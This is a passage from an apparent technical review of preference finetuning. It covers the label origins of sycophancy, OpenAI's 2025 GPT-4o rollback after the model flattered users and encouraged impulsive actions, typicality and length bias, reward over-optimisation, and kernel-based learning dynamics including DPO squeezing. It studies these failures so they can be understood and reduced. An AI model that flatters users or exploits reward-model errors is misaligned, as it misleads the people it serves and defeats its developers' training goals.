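The reward gap comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, this average, rather than the share of comparisons that the agreeing answer wins, equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer.

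Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than correction, because averaging log-odds gives heavy losses a lot of weight. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 and the mean reward is higher for correction.

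Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the average log-odds guarantee a gap in the same direction only if they exceed an error margin. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is wrong by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, which corresponds to a 55.5% preference for agreement. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the slight biases that a small β can magnify.

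Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the misconception in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason makes labels more sycophantic when the prompt's author also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but it would be fairly easy to do so by having the prompt's author and an independent rater judge the same answers.

### Evidence from public reward models

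To measure how often reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers generated to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar across the three model sizes.

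On the other 60–70% of prompts, correction scored higher. These reward models therefore don't always favour agreement, and the overall effect on sycophancy depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their number. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may produce different styles, and they did not control for length or warmth, so an encouraging tone could earn the extra reward even if agreement itself did not. Some prompts also don't contain a clear false belief. One published example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

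The next experiment used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. This also favours high-reward traits, without any training. For example, if 30% of answers agree with the user and all of them outscore every answer that corrects the user, the best of four agrees 76% of the time. In the experiment, as N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

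This result is partly expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It also shows that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The evidence from actual training is a single comparison, in which a version of a supervised model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the original. This is consistent with the theory, but one pair of checkpoints can't separate the effect of the reward tilt from PPO's other effects.

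### The agreement penalty

If the labels can't be fixed, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues ask for the distribution closest to the usual optimum, in KL divergence, among those that are no more sycophantic than the reference model. The answer is a penalty of

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with β = 0.5, m₁/m₀ is e and the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the reward advantage, and agreement returns to 30%. The ranking within the agreeing answers stays the same, as does the ranking within the corrections, so the rest of the reward signal survives.

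The guarantee is modest, since a reference model that is already sycophantic stays that way. The penalty also requires detecting both when the model agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Without the second check, it would penalise the model for confirming true statements. A detector makes mistakes, and training against it may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more helpfulness than a blunter one.

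### The GPT-4o rollback of 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

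OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this shorter statement to 29 April. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

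A made-up example shows how this could happen without a dramatic change. Suppose the main signal scores agreement 0.5 below correction, while user feedback scores it 1.0 above. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, agreement scores 0.2 below correction overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it scores 0.1 above. If β is 0.1 and 30% of the reference model's answers agree, this change in weights moves the optimum from about 5% agreement to 54%.

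OpenAI's explanation fits this mechanism, and users who give thumbs ratings are also judging responses to their own prompts. But the accounts do not show that the ratings caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but *may* have contributed in combination. The company did not publish the reward weights, measurements of agreement before and after, or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

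The accounts are better evidence about testing. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its deployment process, its other offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it measured whether users liked the answers and so shared the bias of a reward built from the same judgement. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

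### Typicality bias

Agreement is a trait of some answers to some prompts. Familiarity is a trait that every answer has to some degree, and a bias towards it would narrow a model's output everywhere. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have such a typicality bias, since psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. They measure familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to a text, and write the reward as

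r(y) = r_true(y) + w × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With unbiased labels, the reference probability has an exponent of 1, and a positive w raises that exponent. If the reference model prefers A to B by 3:1 and w equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9:1. If w is five times β, the ratio becomes 729:1. Typicality bias breaks ties in favour of the answers the reference model already preferred, which matters most for jokes or stories, where many answers are about equally good.

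Zhang and colleagues estimated w using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts the more helpful answer from the difference in log-probability. The estimate of w was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Increasing the log-probability difference from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of w, 0.46 and 0.49.

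The association is solid, but it doesn't by itself show a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one, and a sensible preference for clarity would then appear in the regression as typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) makes the related point that tests of a judge's preference for novelty have to hold an answer's value fixed.

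The size of the predicted collapse also depends on a difference in scale, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression uses the average per token. For answers of T tokens, a per-token weight of w gives an exponent of 1 + w/(βT). With w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent for 100-token answers is 1.057, and a 3:1 ratio grows only to 3.2:1. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give an exponent of 6.7 and a ratio of nearly 1,600:1. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the effect, but for long answers it implies far less sharpening than the formula seems to predict.

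Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five pretrained models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This check does not hold correctness fixed, so raters who cared only about accuracy could produce the same result if the models assign higher probability to accurate answers. GPT-4 produced the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't be the direct explanation there.

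Using language models to label preferences could create a feedback loop, in which training makes a model's writing more predictable and the model, when used as a judge, then rewards predictable text even more. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* followed judges through the stages of their own training and found little sign of this. Post-training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable text. Such judges may still have the bias from the start, as earlier work on finished models suggests.

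### What Verbalized Sampling achieves

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is the most typical joke, but when it asks for several with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, which may resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

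In poems, stories and jokes, this increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with a direct request. People also noticed the difference, and the table gives their average ratings of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
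| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain comes from asking for a list, but for poems and stories more than half comes from the probabilities. The diversity gains were 1.5 to 2 times greater in larger models than in smaller ones, and smaller models lost more quality. Variety also helped when other models trained on 1,000 synthetic mathematics questions. Their average accuracy was 30.6% with questions from a direct request, 34.3% with questions from a plain list, and 36.1% with questions from the basic form of Verbalized Sampling.

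*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage for Verbalized Sampling over a simpler prompt that asks the model to generate all the answers it can. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 responses with the simpler prompt, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The test involved listing facts, so it doesn't contradict the results on poems and stories, but it suggests that the number of answers per request matters more than the stated probabilities.

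Even where the prompt works well, its success is weak evidence that typicality bias caused the collapse, because a model that had collapsed for some other reason, such as a small β, could respond in the same way. It does show that the trained model can still produce much of the variety when prompted differently. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap, in which models can state a distribution but don't reproduce it when asked for single samples in separate requests.

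### Length bias

The covariance formula holds for any bounded trait, including the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose each additional 100 tokens raise the reward by 0.1, which on the Bradley-Terry scale is again a 52.5% preference. Suppose also that the rest of the reward has nothing to do with length, and that the reference model's answers to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, in a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The average length at the optimum then increases by

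(reward per token) × (variance of length) / β = 0.001 × 10,000 / β = 10/β

With β = 0.1, the average answer grows by 100 tokens, to 400. With β = 0.05, it grows by 200. If the standard deviation of answer length were 50 tokens instead of 100, the increases would be a quarter as large, because they are proportional to the variance. For the same reason, sycophancy grows little in a model that already gives the same answer almost every time.

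Early RLHF experiments suggested that length could explain much of the apparent progress. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from a learned reward. The evaluations of the time evidently favoured long answers too. A longer answer may be more complete or just padded, and the labels alone do not distinguish the two.

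The bias towards longer answers has persisted beyond the early datasets, so the Olmo 3 team limited length differences in its chat pairs. Developers can also correct a finished reward model's scores for length, and Zhang and colleagues mention this approach as a way to reduce reward bias more generally. Length-normalised DPO changes how the loss counts long answers, but if the longer answer is labelled as better, the loss still trains the model to favour it.

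### Over-optimisation of learned rewards

Even if raters have no bias, the reward model may make mistakes because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward while real quality falls. The closed-form optimum shows how this can begin suddenly. For example, a model's answers might be split about evenly between good ones, with a true quality of 2, and mediocre ones, with a quality of 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly, but it mistakenly gives a score of 6 to the one answer in 10,000 that is worthless.

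| β | Share of worthless answers | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.09% | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 5.97 | 0.02 |

As β is lowered to 1, the learned reward and the true quality rise together, so a developer would have good reason to keep lowering it. Below 1, the error in the learned reward dominates, and the two no longer rise together. A test set of ordinary answers would probably not have revealed the error, because it affects so few of them.

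*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the classic measurement of this effect, used a large reward model in place of human raters to label training data for smaller reward models. As optimisation against a smaller reward model moved the language model further from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. Replacing human raters made the experiment affordable, but the measure of "true" quality was therefore a model's score rather than human judgement.

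DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The log-ratio that replaces the reward is learned from the same limited pairs, and errors on answers outside the dataset directly affect the model's output probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and two related methods, and the decline sometimes began before the first pass through the data was complete. The plateau in some of Olmo 3's scores as the number of pairs grew may be a more recent example.

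Over-optimisation in DPO is harder to trace to its source than in RLHF. In RLHF, a developer can find errors in the separate reward model by comparing its scores with human judgements of the answers that training made more likely. In DPO, an answer's log-ratio may be high because the labels favoured similar answers or because updates on other pairs raised its probability.

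## How one training update changes other answers

The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one example also changes its predictions on others. The closed-form optimum leaves this out because it treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) calculate how a single gradient step changes the log-probabilities for an example that the step did not use. Their formula is a product of three factors, only one of which depends on the loss, so the same formula covers both SFT and DPO.

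### The three factors

Let u be the example used in the update and o the example under observation. Gradient descent changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = −η × ∇_θ L(u)

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the change in the log-probabilities for o is roughly their slope times Δθ:

Δ log π(o) ≈ ∇_θ log π(o) × Δθ

The parameters affect the log-probabilities and the loss only through the logits, z. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient into two parts:

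∇_θ log π(o) = ∇_z log π(o) × ∇_θ z(o)

∇_θ L(u) = ∇_z L(u) × ∇_θ z(u)

Substituting both and regrouping gives

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

with an error that shrinks with the square of η.

The last factor, G(u) = ∇_z L(u), is the residual, which comes from the loss. When the loss is the negative log-probability of a correct label, the residual is the vector of the model's predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct label's entry. Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step raises the correct label's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. If the model is already nearly certain of the correct label, the residual is close to zero.

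K(o, u), the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of ∇_θ z(o) and the transpose of ∇_θ z(u). It is a matrix with a row and a column for every label, or for every token in the vocabulary if the network is a language model. Each entry measures how strongly a push on one logit for u moves a logit for o. The entries are near zero when the two examples depend on different parameters. If training changes only the network's last layer, K is the identity matrix multiplied by a number that measures how closely the network's internal representations of the two inputs align.

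A(o) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. For each label i,

Δ log π_i = Δz_i − Σ_j π_j × Δz_j

so A subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for o. Raising all logits equally has no effect. Raising the logit of a label that already has 99% of the probability barely changes that label's own log-probability, but it lowers the log-probability of every other label by almost the full amount.

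In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) later compared this to the analysis of forces in physics. The residual is the force, and the other two factors determine how much of it reaches the observed example.

### Handwritten digits

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In a made-up version with only three labels, the model receives an image of a 4 and gives the labels "4", "9" and "1" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose K is a single number times the identity, and η times this number is 1 for another image of a 4, 0.5 for an image of a 9, and 0.05 for an image of a 1.

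| Observed image | Strength (η × K) | "4" | "9" | "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another 4 | 1 | 0.600 → 0.741 | 0.300 → 0.184 | 0.100 → 0.075 |
| A 9 | 0.5 | 0.200 → 0.259 | 0.700 → 0.640 | 0.100 → 0.101 |
| A 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 → 0.051 | 0.050 → 0.049 | 0.900 → 0.899 |

For the image of a 9, the three logits change by 0.20, −0.15 and −0.05. Their weighted average is −0.07, so the log-probability of "4" rises by 0.27. The step has made the model more likely to mistake a 9 for a 4, although the training label was correct. (The formula puts the new probability at 0.262 instead of the exact 0.259, because it ignores the higher-order terms.)

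Conversely, training on images of 9s raises the probability of "9" for images of 4s. Training on each digit's own examples reduces this confusion, but some remains. When Ren and Sutherland trained LeNet, a small image classifier, and averaged its predictions for each digit, the errors clustered in pairs that look alike, such as 4 and 9, 5 and 3, and 8 and 5.

### From single labels to whole answers

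To extend the formula to whole answers, Ren and Sutherland score fixed texts. At every position, the model predicts the next token with the actual earlier tokens of the text in view, a procedure called teacher forcing. Each position then works like a separate classification problem, and the contributions of all the tokens in the training answer add up. For position m in the observed text,

Δ log π(o)_m ≈ −η × Σ_l A(o)_m × K(o, u)_m,l × G(u)_l

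where l runs over the tokens of the training answer. The kernel now compares combinations of a prompt and part of an answer. The formula can therefore describe how training on one answer affects a different answer to the same prompt, as well as answers to other prompts.

In SFT, the residual at each position is the predicted distribution with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually comes next. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, its entry is −0.1 and the other entries sum to 0.1. As the example answer becomes more likely, the residuals shrink and each update pushes the model less.

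DPO has two residuals, which enter with opposite signs. With the sum over tokens left out,

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η × A(o) × [K(o, chosen) × G⁺ − K(o, rejected) × G⁻]

G⁺ = β(1 − a) × (π − chosen token)

G⁻ = β(1 − a) × (π − rejected token)

In this formula, a is σ(β × m), the probability that the DPO formula assigns to the observed label, and m is the margin between the two answers. Each subtraction in the brackets again means taking the predicted distribution and subtracting 1 from the actual token's probability. If both answers begin with the same words, the contributions from those words cancel exactly, because the contexts and next tokens are identical.

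The factor β(1 − a) is the weight β × σ(−β × m) that the DPO loss puts on each answer's log-probability. It is the same for every token of both answers, since the loss depends only on whole answers. How fast it shrinks as the pair becomes well separated depends on β:

| Margin m | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.011 | 0.069 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
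| 20 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.000000001 |

With β = 0.5, training on a pair practically stops once its margin reaches 20. With β = 0.02, the push at a margin of 40 is still more than half its initial strength. A small β therefore weakens each early push but lets training on the pair continue for much longer.

For a fixed positive margin m, the push grows with β until β × m reaches about 1.28, then declines. In the table, raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 at a margin of 8 makes the push more than three times as strong. Ren and Sutherland describe a larger β as weakening the update whenever the margin is positive, which isn't always true.

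The rest of the residual, π minus the answer's token, shrinks for the chosen answer as its tokens become likely, as in SFT. For the rejected answer, it grows as the tokens become unlikely, and its entry for the rejected token approaches −1. Only β(1 − a) therefore slows the push on a rejected answer that the model would hardly ever produce, and pushing down such an unlikely answer causes the squeezing effect.

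Some other preference losses do have a stopping point. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, which is smallest at a margin of 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) stops pushing the two answers apart once the gap between their log-probabilities exceeds a chosen threshold.

### What happened to other texts during SFT

To test these ideas on language models, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 random training examples from each of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For SFT, they used only the prompts and the chosen answers. After every 25 updates, each on a batch of four examples, they measured the log-probabilities of various texts as answers to 500 of the training prompts.

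| Text scored as an answer to a training prompt | Average log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer to that prompt | Rose throughout |
| Chosen answer to another training prompt | Rose throughout, but more slowly |
| Rejected answer to that prompt | Rose slightly, then fell |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answer | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Chosen answer to a prompt outside the training set | Rose slightly, then fell |
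| Unrelated English sentence | Rose slightly, then fell |
| Shuffled words | Fell throughout |

In one run, the chosen answer's average log-probability rose from −130 to −90 within eight epochs (passes through the data). The published curves for the other texts cover five of the six models, all except the larger Qwen, and are broadly similar.

Several comparisons suggest that a text's similarity to the training text affects how its probability changes during finetuning. The probability of unrelated sentences began to fall earlier than that of answers to prompts outside the training set, which share the data's question-and-answer style. The most informative comparison is between training on chosen answers and training on rejected ones. When Ren and Sutherland used SFT on chosen answers, the probability of rephrasings of the chosen answer fell more slowly than that of the model's answer from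 before finetuning, while the probability of rephrasings of the rejected answer fell about as fast as that of the earlier answer. When they trained on rejected answers instead, the pattern reversed.

Answers with similar meanings don't always change the network's parameters in similar ways. Training on a ChatGPT rephrasing of an answer raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts more than that of the original answer. A preference dataset whose chosen answers all come from one model, such as Olmo 3's Think pairs, could therefore spread that model's style far beyond the prompts in the data.

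Ren and Sutherland also suggest that SFT may respond more to format than to meaning, because rewrites that kept the chosen answer's format but changed its meaning usually had higher probabilities than rewrites that did the opposite. This evidence is weaker because they told ChatGPT to use different words as much as possible when keeping the meaning, which could make those rewrites less probable even before finetuning.

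Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall of the middle group by two opposing effects. Training on the chosen answer raises the probability of similar texts through the kernel, but it also lowers the probability of other texts because probabilities must sum to 1. As the chosen answer becomes likely, the residual shrinks and the upward effect weakens until the downward effect is stronger.

That explanation is incomplete, because a smaller residual weakens both effects equally. Halving G in the formula halves the whole change but can't turn a rise into a fall. Something else must change, such as the direction of the residual. Early in training, the model may mostly learn features that the chosen answers share with other texts, such as ordinary English or a conversational tone. Later, the remaining errors may concern details that distinguish one answer from another, so correcting them would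 make the alternatives less likely.

### A possible cause of hallucination

The chosen answers to other training prompts kept becoming more probable after the prompt being tested, even though training never paired them with it. Answers to prompts outside the training set, which have a similar style, eventually became less probable, so a general shift towards the dataset's style doesn't explain the difference. Learning an answer to one prompt apparently makes it more probable after unrelated prompts too.

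Ren and Sutherland propose that this causes some hallucinations, in which a finetuned model answers one question with a phrase or fact it learned from the answer to another. For example, a model trained on an answer that dates one bridge to 1932 might give 1932 for a different bridge.

Ren and Sutherland's experiment shows that probability gains spread to other answers, but it doesn't show hallucinations, because they did not count false statements in generated answers. A whole answer can also become vastly more likely and still be too improbable to appear in practice. If its log-probability rises from −180 to −140, its probability grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷ but is still only about 10⁻⁶¹. A much smaller change would be enough for the model to borrow a date or a short phrase, but averages over whole answers don't show which tokens became more likely.

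As support, they cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that models hallucinate more after learning new facts during SFT. This could be because facts spread to the wrong questions, but it could also be because training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make confident claims about things it doesn't know. A more direct test would be to add invented facts to the training answers and count how often each one appears in answers to unrelated questions.

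### How stable is the kernel?

The formula holds for any single small step, whatever the kernel is at that step. Explaining a whole training run requires a further assumption, because the accumulated effect would be unpredictable if the kernel changed completely every few steps. In the classic theory of very wide networks, the kernel stays constant throughout training. Ren and Sutherland consider that too strong an assumption for language models and assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable.

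They calculated the kernel directly for MNIST, using 20 images of each digit over 1,000 epochs. The kernel's overall size changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits influenced each other most was fairly stable after the first few dozen epochs.

The same calculation is impractical for a large language model. With 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of the two matrices that make up the kernel has more than 200 trillion entries, and every token position needs its own pair. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to refusals of harmless requests, calls the direct calculation infeasible at this scale and limits its analysis to the first token of an answer.

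Ren and Sutherland instead divided the observed changes in log-probability by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel. This bound was relatively stable during both SFT and DPO. That is only indirect evidence that the kernel is stable, because the kernel can change while the bound stays the same. The bound is also calculated from the same changes in log-probability that the kernel is supposed to explain.

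One of their findings conflicts with their account of the SFT experiment. They had expected the kernel between ordinary answers and shuffled words to be very small, leaving only the downward pressure. But the lower bound for shuffled words was high, especially late in training, so the kernel must have been large. Training on normal text apparently has a strong negative influence on shuffled words, so the size of a kernel doesn't show whether a text will become more or less likely.

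Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested larger models. They compared the kernel before supervised finetuning with the kernel after each of ten epochs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two kernels differ only in overall size. For Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average similarity was above 0.99 in most cases across financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. It was still at least 0.985 when they updated all of Qwen's parameters instead of a small added set. In one set of 50-epoch runs, it stayed at about 0.998 or higher at reasonable learning rates.

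These numbers are less reassuring than they look because they depend on a simplified kernel, which adds up the gradients of all the logits and so gives one number for each pair of inputs. The decomposition needs a separate entry for every pair of tokens. A high cosine similarity can also hide large changes in relative influence. If a kernel's entries had an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, randomly rearranging them would still give a similarity of about 0.99 with the original. Wang and colleagues tested only supervised finetuning, so for DPO the evidence is still the lower bound from much smaller models.

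Theory doesn't guarantee a stable kernel either. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) analyses a simplified network whose kernel stays constant in one training regime. In another, the kernel changes as fast as the loss, and the network learns new features from the data. Researchers have often taken a constant kernel as a sign that a network learns no features, although *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes this. The kernel may well remain stable if preference finetuning mostly strengthens or weakens features from pretraining, but if it creates new ones, similarities measured at the start could become misleading.

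Evidence that the kernel approximation holds in actual finetuning is mixed. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that finetuning often followed kernel-like dynamics when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that the approximation failed in some of these experiments. They also criticise other studies for assuming, without measuring, that a finetuned model stays close enough to the original for the approximation to hold.

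They enforce this closeness by penalizing the squared distance between the new parameters and the pretrained ones. For a squared loss and a smooth network, they prove a bound on the gap between the finetuned model and its linear approximation. Too strong a penalty reduces performance on the new task. The KL penalty in preference finetuning doesn't give the same guarantee, because it restricts the model's output probabilities, and two models with similar outputs can have very different parameters.

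Some later work relies on Ren and Sutherland's assumption that relative influence is stable without testing it again. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, cites their check and calls a version of the assumption a "reasonable hypothesis".

### Small steps and fixed texts

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent with small steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Parameters with small gradients then have more influence than the kernel in the formula gives them. Malladi and colleagues extended the kernel theory to Adam, so this problem is manageable in principle, but similarities calculated for plain gradient descent may not hold for Adam. Batches are less of a problem, because the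 effects of the examples in a batch add up when steps are small.

A more important limitation for side effects is that the framework tracks the probabilities of fixed texts. When a model writes its own answer, an early change in wording alters the context for everything that follows, so a small shift at one token can lead to a completely different answer. Ren and Sutherland say their analysis doesn't directly cover RLHF with PPO unless the implementation uses teacher forcing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) extends kernel analysis to reinforcement learning.

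A fixed text can also become less likely while the model's answers keep the same meaning, as in the earlier example of ten ways to say "Paris". The probed texts are a tiny sample of everything the model could write. If all of them become less likely, some other text must become more likely, but we can't tell which from the probed texts alone.

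## What happens when an unlikely answer is pushed down

A DPO update lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and the softmax then determines which other answers gain probability. If the rejected answer was already unlikely, the most likely answer gains probability and most others lose it, including answers the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why almost every text they tracked during DPO became less likely.

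### One step with four answers

Suppose a model can give only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and training changes their logits directly with a step size of 1. Pushing one answer down lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability and raises the logit of each other answer by that other answer's probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also derives, for reinforcement learning, that the other logits rise in proportion to their answers' probabilities. If training pushes down D, D's logit falls by 0.98, while those of A, B and C rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08. The table shows the probabilities after one step.

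| Answer pushed down | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When D is pushed down, A's probability rises by about 0.11, although D started with only 0.02. About 85% of A's gain comes from B and C, which lose probability even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises much more. After two more pushes on D, the probabilities are 0.95 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.01 for C. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of all three other answers.

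For a small step that pushes down answer y, another answer i gains only if

p_i + p_y > Σ_j p_j²

In this example, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.537. If the rejected answer y is D, another answer gains only if its probability is above 0.517, so only A gains. If y is A, every other answer gains. The sum is large when one answer has most of the probability, so squeezing is strongest when the model is already confident and the rejected answer is very unlikely.

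### What the proof covers

Ren and Sutherland analyse a classifier in which training changes only the last layer. They prove that a negative update always lowers the probability of the label it targets and raises that of the most likely other label. They describe the other effects as trends. Likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the targeted label is less likely.

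They also state in the main text that the lost probability is guaranteed to go "largely" to the most likely label, but their proof shows only that this label gains some probability. If all labels start out equally likely, their own analysis shows that the lost probability spreads evenly over the others.

A simulation with 50 labels illustrates the trends. When the model gave most of the probability to a handful of labels and the update pushed down the most likely one, the others in that group became more likely and the remaining labels hardly changed. When the update instead pushed down a label with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the most likely label became more likely and all the others became less likely, even those that had been fairly likely.

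The proof leaves out DPO's push on the chosen answer, which can cancel the squeezing. If C is the chosen answer and D the rejected one, and both pushes have equal weight, C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the logits of A and B don't change. A then falls from 0.70 to 0.62. In a language model, the cancellation is exact only where the two answers have the same preceding text, because after they diverge the model predicts their next tokens in different contexts. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

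### Where the probability went during DPO

Ren and Sutherland used off-policy pairs in their DPO experiment, with the same two datasets and kinds of text as in their SFT experiment. Chosen answers often became more likely at first, but less likely later. The rejected answers, rephrasings, unrelated sentences and shuffled words also became less likely.

Probabilities fell at rates that fit the idea that updates spread to similar texts. They fell more slowly for chosen answers than for their rephrasings, and faster for rejected answers than for theirs. They also fell more slowly for rephrasings of chosen answers than for rephrasings of rejected ones, although neither appeared in training. The model was therefore learning the preference even as both chosen and rejected answers became less likely.

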